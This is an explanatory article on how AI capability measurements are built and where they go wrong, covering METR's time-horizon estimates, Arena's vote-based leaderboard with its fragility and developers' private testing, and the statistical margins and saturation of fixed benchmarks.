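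Most tasks longer than a minute come from HCAST, a collection of tasks on which METR timed 140 engineers. It recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks. The original horizon study used 286 successful HCAST attempts on 97 tasks, or about three per task, and the same person often attempted several tasks. METR paid $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for success and for being fastest. Only one person per task could win the speed bonus, so Witkin reasoned that most people would earn more by working slowly.

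Kwa and colleagues instead describe an incentive to hurry. Contractors could guess quickly or give up on a hard task and move on to one where they expected to earn more. METR discards these failed attempts. The people who would have needed longest are presumably the most likely to give up, so the remaining times would be too short, especially on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. Discarding the failures would make models' horizons look too short, while slow work for hourly pay would make them look too long. Neither Witkin nor Kwa and colleagues estimate the size of either effect.

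Witkin cites evidence from METR's own appendix. METR asked contractors to fix problems in one of its internal code projects and compared their times with those of the employees who maintain it. The maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster. In one case, a maintainer took 5 minutes and a contractor took 81.

The comparison covers only four problems, and one contractor's solution still needed changes before METR could have used it. Knowing the project also helped with these problems, while METR tries to make such knowledge unnecessary in its suite, so the gap is probably smaller in the suite. But the direction of the gap isn't in dispute, since METR also expects people who know a project to be faster.

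The same experiment also supports METR's choice of newcomers. The models' success rates were roughly what the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. For example, maintainers needed less than five minutes to write simple comments across ten files, but a contractor needed 93 minutes and the models failed all 30 attempts. A newcomer's time is therefore the better predictor of whether a model will succeed. A maintainer's time is more useful for estimating how much work an employer would save, so Witkin is right that someone who reads a five-hour horizon as five hours of an experienced employee's work may overestimate the saving several times over.

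### Constant and uneven bias

Kwa and defenders of the chart both answer that a constant error in the human times leaves the doubling time unchanged. This matters to forecasters because their dates depend more on the doubling time than on the current horizon. Kwa and colleagues calculated that halving the horizon of OpenAI's o1 would delay an extrapolated date for month-long tasks by about 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

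Witkin answers that the bias is unlikely to be constant. A specialist might finish a long task in a fraction of a contractor's time, but can't save much on a task that takes everyone a few seconds. If so, METR has overestimated the length of long tasks more than that of short ones, which makes progress look faster than it is.

The reply to Witkin works fairly well for six years of data but poorly for one. From GPT-2 to o3, the measured horizon grew from 2 seconds to 110 minutes, or about 11.7 doublings. Suppose METR's task times are exact for the shortest tasks but increasingly inflated for longer ones, until two-hour tasks are ten times too long. That error would account for 3.3 of the doublings, so the true doubling time would be about nine and a half months instead of seven, which is still very fast growth. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, the horizon on the newer suite rose from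 60 to 320 minutes, only 2.4 doublings. If METR's times are inflated twice as much for five-hour tasks as for one-hour tasks, one of those doublings disappears and the doubling time becomes 1.7 times as long.

Kwa and colleagues found what looks like a real case of uneven bias when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing software bugs. The benchmark's human times are estimates for an engineer who has already spent a few hours with the code. When METR had contractors try a few of the tasks, four from the "under 15 minutes" group took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, though the calculation counted them as 3.9 minutes each. Two from the "1 to 4 hours" group took about as long as labeled.

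Human time estimates that are too low only for easy tasks mainly reduce the horizons of weak models, which makes the trend steeper. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks, while o1 had horizons of 51 and 39 minutes, respectively. The doubling time on SWE-bench Verified was about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks. Six tasks are too few to prove that the estimates explain the whole difference, and the two sets of tasks also differ in content. Still, uneven errors in human times could plausibly change a doubling time by a factor of two.

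METR had also tested its trend by multiplying each task's length by a random factor, which changed the result very little. This suggests that random errors matter little, but it can't rule out an error that grows with task length, because random factors are as likely to shorten long tasks as to lengthen them. Kwa argues in his note for METR that even an error that depends on length shouldn't affect the long-run doubling time much, because the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length. That agrees with the calculation for GPT-2 and o3. His argument doesn't extend to the apparent speedup in 2025, so Tom Cunningham's objection about untimed long tasks is serious.

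Witkin suspects that training data adds another uneven bias. By his count, almost two thirds of the HCAST task families he could identify were public in some form, about half of them with solutions. Barry checked part of this by leaving out the tasks that METR itself had published. Most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5 to 10%, and some went up. This check would not detect the effect of solutions that a model learned from other websites.

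### Equal multiples and unequal gains

METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption in October 2026 using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve that could rise or stay flat but not fall, so longer tasks could not become easier on average.

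This curve is the only change in the simpler of their two versions. The fuller version also gives every task its own difficulty, which depends on the task's human time and family but can differ from what they predict. It also accounts for the tendency of a model's repeated attempts at a task to turn out alike. If the attempts were independent, the standard analysis would predict that about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. A sixth attempt at the same task therefore adds much less information than a first attempt at a new one.

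Tasks that took people longer were fairly steadily harder for AI, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty barely rose. On average, a task that took people 25 minutes was hardly more difficult for AI than one that took them 3. Nguyen and Fithian don't establish why, but one possible reason is that people spent much of their time on work that doesn't necessarily make a task harder for a model. In METR's recordings of its contractors, people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

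Where a model's chance of success falls only slowly as tasks get longer, a small improvement raises its time horizon a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the log-odds of success fall by 0.1 per doubling of task length between 3 and 30 minutes, and by 0.6 per doubling after that. To raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30, a model has to gain about 0.33 in log-odds, enough to turn a 50% chance on a given task into 58%. To go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, it has to gain about 2.0, enough to turn a 50% chance into 88%. Both steps are tenfold increases, so they look equally tall on METR's logarithmic chart.

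The reanalysis mostly changes the estimates for older models. The largest changes are for six models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same. The flat stretch matters for comparing the pace of progress in 2023 and 2025, but not for judging how good Opus 4.6 was.

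Because a more flexible curve will nearly always fit existing data better, Nguyen and Fithian also tested predictions. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curves to four groups and predicted the results in the fifth, repeating this for each group. Both versions of their curve predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures. The straight-line model in this comparison was a version of METR's method in which all models share one slope, which Barry had already found to predict better than the original. For most individual models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, so the case for the new curve depends on combining results from many models.

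The points on METR's chart may be a good picture of models' relative ability, even where the labels in minutes are misleading. The fuller version gives every model an ability score with no natural unit. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled these scores to the chart's axis, they matched METR's horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match. The rescaled scores were visibly closer to METR's horizons than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons were. A model's ability score depends on its results across the whole suite, and the flat stretch covers only part of it. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and their calculation doesn't use release dates.

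The reanalysis assumes that the tasks represent real ones and that the human times are meaningful, although 29% of those times are experts' estimates rather than measurements. Its curve also ends at 30 hours, where the tasks end. Beyond that there could be another flat stretch or a steep one, so a rise from a one-week horizon to a four-week horizon might reflect a small improvement or a very large one.

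*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) raises the broader objection that benchmark scores can rank models but can't measure the distances between them. Nguyen and Fithian partly answer this for METR's suite by expressing distances as changes in the chance of success. But nobody knows how much a given change in that chance matters outside the suite.

### One model, two models and a trend

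METR's horizon for a single model is typically uncertain by a factor of about two in each direction in the middle of the suite's range, and by more near the end of the range. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is good evidence that it could complete many tasks that take a person a full working day, which the 14 solved tasks also show directly, but it is too imprecise to distinguish a 12-hour horizon from one of 8 or 20 hours. A METR researcher, replying to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, agreed that this model's true horizon was too long for the suite to measure accurately.

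A comparison between two models can be more precise than the estimate for either one, so the data can separate two models even when their intervals overlap. This addresses the post's complaint that METR's intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap although the newer model is obviously better. Suppose model A has a horizon of 1 hour on an unusually hard sample of tasks and 3 hours on an easy one, while model B has horizons of 2 and 6 hours on the same samples. Their ranges overlap, but B's horizon is twice A's on both samples. The METR researcher likewise argued that differences between models are generally significant because most of the uncertainty comes from the task suite.

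The protection is only partial, though, because models don't all find the same tasks hard. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.7 between two models' success rates across tasks, which fell to 0.38 after they removed the effects of task length and each model's overall ability. In his note, Kwa describes the error bars for comparisons as only "a bit smaller" and sees little point in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. METR's chart doesn't show how uncertain a comparison is, because the bootstrap redraws the tasks separately for each model. To measure that uncertainty, an analyst would have to redraw the same tasks for both models and calculate the ratio of their time horizons each time.

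Comparisons between models can also mislead when the figures come from different versions of the suite. GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes on the first version and 214 on the second, while Opus 4.5 had 289 and 320. Opus 4.5's horizon was therefore 2.1 times GPT-5's on the first version and 1.5 times on the second. Dividing the new figure for Opus 4.5 by the old one for GPT-5 gives 2.3, which is higher than either ratio.

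Shared errors matter least for a trend over many years. If the suite contains unusually hard tasks, every model's horizon is too short, but the slope barely changes. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days between 2019 and 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days, which is much narrower in relative terms than the interval for any recent model's horizon. The trend also does not depend on the particular curve. shash42 suspected that METR's type of curve almost guaranteed exponential growth, but a METR employee replied that many other curves produce the same trend.

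The choice of tasks affects the measured doubling time more over shorter periods. When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, it recalculated its trends. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, partly because METR had to reuse its old estimates for the three earliest models. But the recalculation cut the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 from 109 to 89. The new tasks had lowered the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. An apparent speedup of a fifth within a year or two could therefore come from a change in the tasks rather than in the models.

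Even the long record doesn't establish what kind of growth is occurring. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) reanalyzes the data with a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each task, as the model Nguyen and Fithian later used also does. Moss fits four growth curves, including a steady exponential and one that keeps accelerating. All four match the existing data equally well and differ only in their forecasts.

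## Tests of leaderboards built on votes

An Arena score also comes from a fitted curve, but this one predicts which of two answers a visitor will prefer. Researchers outside Arena have tested how easily the ranking changes and how much influence AI developers have over it. Arena publishes its ranking code and some of its votes, so critics and defenders can often check each other's numbers.

### From votes to ratings

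A simple count of wins would favor models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena avoids this with the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts every vote from the difference between two ratings:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

A program searches for the ratings that make all the recorded votes most probable. These ratings also predict results for pairs of models that voters never compared. If A wins two votes against C for every one it loses, and C wins three against B for every two it loses, the predicted odds of A beating B are 2 × 1.5, or 3 to 1. The prediction can fail if C beats B mainly on poetry and A beats C mainly on code.

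Visitors can also declare a tie. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains that Arena counts each decided vote twice and each tie as one win plus one loss, so a tie is worth half a win to each model. If A gets 50 wins, 30 losses and 20 ties against B, A's share of wins is 60%, which corresponds to a lead of 70 points. Without the ties, its share would be 62.5% and its lead 89 points.

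Arena calculates leaderboard scores by multiplying the fitted values by 400, adding 1,000, and shifting them so that an old reference model, Mixtral 8x7B, has 1,114 points. In a technical post, Arena calls the multiplication and addition "purely cosmetic". A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, as in chess, because Arena specified a logistic curve with base 10 when the site launched in 2023. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces code from Arena's notebook that also sets the base to 10. However, Arena's technical post and Huang and colleagues both write the win probability with the natural base e. Taken literally, their formulas would give a model with a 100-point lead only a 56% chance of winning.

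| Lead in points | Expected share of votes, with ties as half-wins |
|---|---|
| 4 | 50.6% |
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 34 | 54.9% |
| 55 | 57.8% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

Only differences between ratings matter, so each table of ratings can have its own zero point. In the sample output of *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's ranking software, Gemini 2.5 Pro comes first with 1,124 points. Granite 4.1 8B, a small model, had 1,305 on the text leaderboard of November 2026. These two numbers don't show that Granite is better, because they come from different tables.

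### What first place leaves open

On November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) ranked 427 models on its text board from 9.2 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, and Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1,520. Readers may overestimate what first place means, because a 7-point lead predicts only 51 wins in 100. Carbon's expected share was only 55% against the model in 15th place, which trailed it by 34 points.

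A week earlier, when Carbon led by 4 points, the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) told readers to treat the two as tied. In the same standings, 20th and 28th place were 5 points apart. A list of ranks alone hides how close the scores are. The bank MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026) numbers the models from Arena's April standings in order, and a client could easily assume that the 20th model is much weaker than the 10th.

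First place also depends on the board. Arena describes its text board as a ranking for "everyday chat". *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth on that board but led Arena's separate board for agents, where Carbon was fourth and Argon eleventh. Other organizations use similar-looking scales. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives Carbon 1,609 points on AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work, which is 69 fewer than Kimi K3.1 Pro. On Arena's text board, Carbon was 41 points ahead of Kimi in mid-November. Carbon's higher score on AA-Briefcase (1,609, against 1,527 on Arena's text board) doesn't show that it is better at knowledge work than at chat.

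Comparing scores from different dates is also risky. Argon entered the text board at 1,525 points and had 1,520 two months later. New votes and new opponents change every estimate, so the drop doesn't mean Argon got worse. Arena also changes its method. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that the site had turned into contests, and it warned that scores would shift slightly (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). These chats contain longer and harder requests, with more programming.

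Some readers underestimate progress because they treat the rating as an amount of ability. Claude Opus 4.6, which joined the board in February 2026, had 1,503 points in late November, and Anthropic's much newer Fable 5.2 had 1,502. These scores alone might suggest that Anthropic had achieved nothing in nine months, but the longest time horizons grew from about 12 hours to a work week in that period. Both measurements can be right, because many everyday questions are too easy to reveal the difference. Arena created a board from the most expert-level 5.5% of its prompts and found that these separated models more sharply.

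A preference is also weaker evidence of capability than a correct answer. A visitor who asks about an unfamiliar subject may not be able to tell which answer is true, and many requests have no true answer. Huang and colleagues note that poetry and movie recommendations are among Arena's most common topics.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes someone would have to delete to change the top model. Trying every set of deletions would take too long, so they estimated how much removing each vote would shift the gap between two models. They then deleted the votes whose removal would narrow the gap most and recalculated all the ratings. The recalculation ensures that the method can't wrongly classify a ranking as fragile, though it can still miss one that is.

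In a public set of 57,477 Arena votes, deleting two votes (0.003%) moved GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview, another version of the same OpenAI model. GPT-4-1106-preview had lost both deleted votes to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have an unusually large effect because a vote's influence on a rating is proportional to the difference between the predicted chance of winning and the result. A loss when a model had a 95% chance of winning affects its rating almost twice as much as a loss at even odds.

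Even so, the formula gives a shift of only about a quarter of a point from two upsets if a model has 5,000 votes against equally good opponents. The two versions of GPT-4 must have been practically tied, and a reader who already treated them as tied would have learned little from the reversal. Carbon's 7-point lead in November 2026 was harder to erase. Doing so by deleting only Carbon's wins against close rivals would mean removing about 2% of all Carbon's votes.

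The same test gave widely varying results for other rankings. Deleting just 17 of 109,892 professional basketball games changed the top team. On MT-Bench, in which experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, changing the top model required deleting 92 of 3,355 judgments, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues think the experts and the questions probably explain this stability. MT-Bench also included only six models, so there were fewer close rivals.

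The deletions behind the 0.003% all push the ranking the same way, so the figure is not an error rate, though it is easy to misread as one. Confidence intervals reflect chance, and random votes for and against a model mostly cancel out. When Huang and colleagues instead deleted a random 1% of the Arena votes, about 575 of them, the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. On every other board they tested, the leader stayed first in all 100.

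Taking the intervals into account helps only somewhat. When Huang and colleagues counted models with overlapping intervals as tied, 29 deletions still changed the group in first place. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) also tested reversing votes, and three reversals changed the leader on the same Arena data. Putting a new leader ahead by more than the intervals took on average 13 times as many changes across the paper's datasets. Random changes barely affected the order.

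The worst case matters most when somebody is trying to cheat. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a few hundred planted votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top of Arena's ranking. Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for planted votes, because they are calculated as if nobody voted to produce a particular result. Arena has filtered out users with statistically abnormal voting patterns since September 2025.

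### Private tests and the best of many scores

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied how developers take part in Arena. They combined records of about 2 million votes on 243 models, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with models on the board, and they disclosed that the study grew out of their own experience of submitting models.

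Arena let developers test unreleased models under anonymous names and keep the results private. Singh and colleagues found that Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, tested 27 model variants this way from January to March 2025, and Google tested 10. They found none from academic laboratories.

Choosing the best of many noisy scores inflates the result, even if the models tested are identical. Suppose a company tests five copies of a model whose true rating is 1,400, and each measurement has a standard error of 10 points. The results might be 1,391, 1,396, 1,401, 1,405 and 1,413. If the company publishes only the last one, the published score is 13 points too high by chance. On average, the best of five such scores is 12 points too high, the best of ten is 15 points too high, and the best of 27 is about 20 points too high.

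Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so a 17-point difference is ordinary noise. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. When the versions differ, the higher score can reflect a real improvement as well as luck, though perhaps an improvement only by the standards of Arena's visitors.

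The study found that Arena showed some developers' models much more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from OpenAI and Google appeared in up to 34% of contests, while the maximum for Reka, a startup, was 3.3%. Extra contests don't directly raise a rating, but they make it more precise and give the developer more examples of what visitors ask. Those examples are useful because requests repeat, with about 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appearing again word for word in January.

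To see how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different shares of Arena data. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts on which an AI judge picks the better answer.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard against Llama 3.1 8B | Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
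| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the knowledge score fell slightly. This is good evidence that training can make answers more appealing without making a model more knowledgeable. It is weaker evidence about Arena itself, because no human voted.

Arena also retired models, often without announcement. Singh and colleagues counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing, while Arena officially listed 47 as retired. A retired model's rating is based on old requests, but the requests users send change over time. For example, the share of prompts in English fell from over 80% in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed how the others ranked. The simulation used invented win rates, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how large it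 is on Arena.

### Arena's reply

In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the company disputed several findings and promised some changes.

| Criticism | Arena's reply | Does the reply stand? |
|---|---|---|
| Private testing can add 100 points | That figure comes from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores; the real effect is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes | Yes |
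| Identical models received different scores | Their confidence intervals overlap | Yes, but selection exploits exactly this noise |
| Large companies get special treatment | Any developer may test as many variants as capacity allows | Partly: equal permission still led to very unequal use |
| The testing policy was unstated | Rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024 | Partly: Arena promised to add that developers may test several variants |
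| Open models account for only 8.8% | The figure is 40.9% if it includes all models with downloadable weights | Yes, for open models as a whole |
| Arena data improves performance by 112% | The experiment used ArenaHard, not votes on Arena | Yes |
| Leading developers' models appear more often | Arena shows the best models more often to improve the visitor's experience | It explains the policy but doesn't remove the data advantage |

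The disagreement about open models comes mostly from different definitions of "open". The May 2025 version of the paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models that have downloadable weights but are otherwise less open. These add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

The same version gives inconsistent results for its simulation of private testing, with about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena's estimate of 11 points is more believable. After 3,000 votes against equal opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, and the best of 50 such scores is on average about 14 points too high. Ties reduce the error somewhat, which brings the result close to Arena's. The bias shrinks as people vote on the released model. If 27,000 new votes join the original 3,000, an 11-point bias falls to about 1 point. But companies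 advertise their scores on launch day, before those votes arrive, and 11 points would have been enough to change the leader in November 2026.

Arena had earlier responded to criticism by stressing that it published scores only for publicly released models. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, found this reply disappointing. It doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that tests many variants can choose which one to release. Willison wanted a footnote beside each leading model giving the number of variants its developer had tried and their scores.

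Arena has since adopted part of the remedy. Since September 2025 it has marked a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until enough people have voted after the release. In its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena explicitly allows developers to test several private variants and promises to publish a list of retired models. It also says that it reweights votes so that unequal sampling doesn't bias the scores. Readers can now tell that a new score may be inflated, but they can't estimate by how much, because Arena still gives private results only to the developer and the policy doesn't require anyone to disclose how many variants a company tried.

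### The Llama 4 Maverick that nobody could download

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and drew attention to its very high rank on Arena. The ranked model was an experimental version, different from the one released for download. Willison describes the resulting scandal and what he calls a "pseudo-apology" from Arena.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later explained the difference on a podcast, saying that the released version "has no tuning for that at all, so it's further down" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The experimental version was still in the top ten in the sample output of Arena's ranking software, which uses data from July 2025. The released version ranked 260th in November 2026. Newer models account for much of that drop, but it also ranked below Llama 3.1 405B, an older Meta model.

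The votes for the experimental version were probably sound, since visitors preferred its answers. But the score belonged to another model, so developers who chose Maverick because of its rank made a mistake that no confidence interval could have revealed. Arena now requires a developer to confirm in writing that a model on early release is identical to the one it will publish, and removes the score if it finds a difference.

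### Length and style

Visitors also respond to how an answer looks. Willison notes that bulleted lists and answers of a particular length tend to do better on Arena, whatever the model's quality. A developer can therefore gain points by changing the format of the answers.

Arena's correction, called style control, adds style features such as length to the Bradley–Terry formula, so the predicted result of a vote depends on differences in those features as well as on the difference between the two ratings. Suppose one model's answers are twice as long as its rival's and win 60% of the votes, which the ordinary formula would turn into a 70-point lead. If answers of double length win 55% of votes between otherwise equal models, length explains 35 of those points, and the corrected lead is 35 points.

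This calculation can't distinguish padding from useful detail. If a longer answer wins because it includes a step that the shorter one left out, the correction still lowers the winning model's score, so readers of the corrected board will underrate that model. The correction also misses any feature that Arena doesn't measure. In August 2025, Arena found that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes in ordinary chat, so it returned to the uncorrected formula on its search board while it studied the difference.

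Arena has also found biases unrelated to the answers. In the new votes it added in May 2026, visitors favored the model on the left of the screen. They also favored models from the same company as the model they had been chatting with before the contest. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the ratings.

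## Audits of benchmarks: small gaps and saturation

A fixed test is scored with an answer key, so voters' tastes don't matter. Scores still depend on which questions the test happens to contain, and companies often publish tiny leads without a margin of error. For example, OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra shows the model leading Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash by 74.1% to 73.8% on the programming test DeepSWE.

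### How large a gap has to be

Suppose one model scores 71.2% and another 70.4% on a test of 400 questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. If p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions, the typical chance error in a score, called its standard error, is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

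For 71.2% on 400 questions, this gives 2.3 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% margin of about 4.4 points, so the first model's true score could easily be anywhere from 67% to 76%. The second model's margin is almost the same. The margin for the gap between them is larger, about 6.3 points, because both scores have sampling error. The test would need about 25,000 questions for a gap of 0.8 points to exceed its margin.

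This calculation treats the models as if they had answered different questions. Because they answered the same ones, an analyst can compare them question by question, which removes much of the chance variation. Only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the gap. For a small gap, the margin is roughly 1.96 × √(d ÷ n), where d is the share of such questions. If that share is a fifth, the margin falls from 6.3 points to 4.4.

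A fifth is a realistic figure. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of a gap, calculated question by question, is usually about the same as that of a single model's score. Readers who have only the two scores can therefore estimate the gap's margin of error. They can dismiss the 0.8-point lead without a formula, because it amounts to about three questions. Even if the leader answered everything its rival did plus three more, two equally good models would produce such a split by chance one time in four, as often as three coin tosses all land the same way.

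Running the test several times helps, because models often answer the same question differently each time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, one in the web app and one through Epoch AI's own software. The model solved six problems in each run, but only four were the same. Averaging over many runs reduces this variation, but not the variation due to which questions the test happens to contain. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, Wang calculates that a gap between two models has to reach about 11 points to be statistically significant if the analyst ignores that both answered the same questions. Comparing the models question by question lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and averaging over repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

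The number of questions can make a test look more precise than it is. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage is likely to miss several questions about it. When Miller accounted for this in real results, the standard error tripled, so the test measured a model's overall score about as precisely as 1,000 unrelated questions would.

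Miller's invented comparison of two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, shows how these corrections can change a conclusion.

| Test | Questions | Galleon's lead | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 5,000 | +2.5 points | +1.2 to +3.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | −3.1 points | −7.2 to +1.0 |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | −2.7 points | −6.1 to +0.7 |

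Only Galleon's lead on MATH is hard to explain by chance. Dreadnought leads on the other two tests, and by wider margins, so a reader who counts wins would choose Dreadnought.

Comparing every pair of models in a large table also produces false positives. Ten models form 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% significance level would still mark about two pairs as different. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) develops tests for comparing many models at once.

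### Errors outside the margin

Adding questions shrinks the margin of error, but it doesn't reduce an error that affects the whole test. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) tried four wordings of the instructions for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%. On a test of 10,000 questions, the usual 95% interval for such a score would be about 1.4 points wide, so the wording could matter as much as chance in which questions were sampled.

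Using another AI model as the judge adds more error. In Messing's analysis of a safety test, the choice of judge was the largest source of uncertainty, while the wording of the instructions hardly mattered. Across the safety and political-ideology applications, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% too small, so the real uncertainty was two to three times as large.

Tools and computing budgets can matter much more than wording. The forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, scored over 32% on FrontierMath when OpenAI told it to use a programming tool, but 11% when Epoch AI tested it with Epoch's own software. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better software, more computation or a different subset of the problems. Random variation in the choice of problems can't plausibly explain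 a 21-point gap on tests of 180 and 290 problems.

GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 have a similar explanation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the standard setup let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, while the other also preserved its internal reasoning between steps. OpenAI states below its results that each score is the highest at any effort setting, so its table involves some of the same picking of the best of many results that inflated Arena scores.

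A model may also have seen the questions, or their answers, during training. OpenAI worried about this with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, so OpenAI built a new version using flaws from the previous three months, on which Astra scored 39.0%. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Memorization may explain part of these drops, but the recent flaws may also have been harder to exploit. The new test still confirmed that Astra was far better than Sol.

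A developer's access to a benchmark's answers doesn't always visibly raise its model's score. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had 28 of the 48 problems in the benchmark's top tier, with solutions, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it didn't. Leaked answers would have produced the opposite pattern, but with so few problems the difference was not statistically significant.

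### What benchmark papers report

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at six leading conferences, up to 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. This figure is approximate because reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately across the review's questions.

Without error bars, readers can't judge small gaps between scores. The results may still be right, and a 30-point gap on 1,000 questions is convincing without a statistical test. Applying Miller's formula wouldn't always solve the problem, because it requires a random sample of questions, and only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling, while 42.6% reused data from earlier benchmarks. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that uses numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple because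 students take it without calculators. A high score is therefore weak evidence of performance on problems with larger numbers, even if the confidence interval is narrow.

The review covers research papers, not companies' announcements, so it can't show how often a press release exaggerates a lead.

### When the best models score alike

As the best scores approach a test's ceiling, the gaps between them often become smaller than the margins of error. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its best models are statistically indistinguishable and approaching the highest score the test seems to allow. If they are indistinguishable but far below that ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. For example, five models that all score 30% may share a weakness, and a new training method that fixes it would let the test separate models again.

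To measure saturation, Akhtar and colleagues compare the best model with the fifth best:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the gap

saturation index = exp(−R²)

If the two scores are equal, R is 0 and the index is 1. A gap of one standard error gives 0.37, and a gap of two gives 0.02. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9.

The result depends heavily on how the study calculates the standard error. It replaces the number of questions with its square root, so a test of 1,000 questions counts as if it had about 32. This keeps a few very large benchmarks from dominating the analysis.

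| Best and fifth-best scores on 1,000 questions | Index with the default (32 questions) | Index with all 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 92% and 90% | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| 92% and 88% | 0.75 | below 0.001 |

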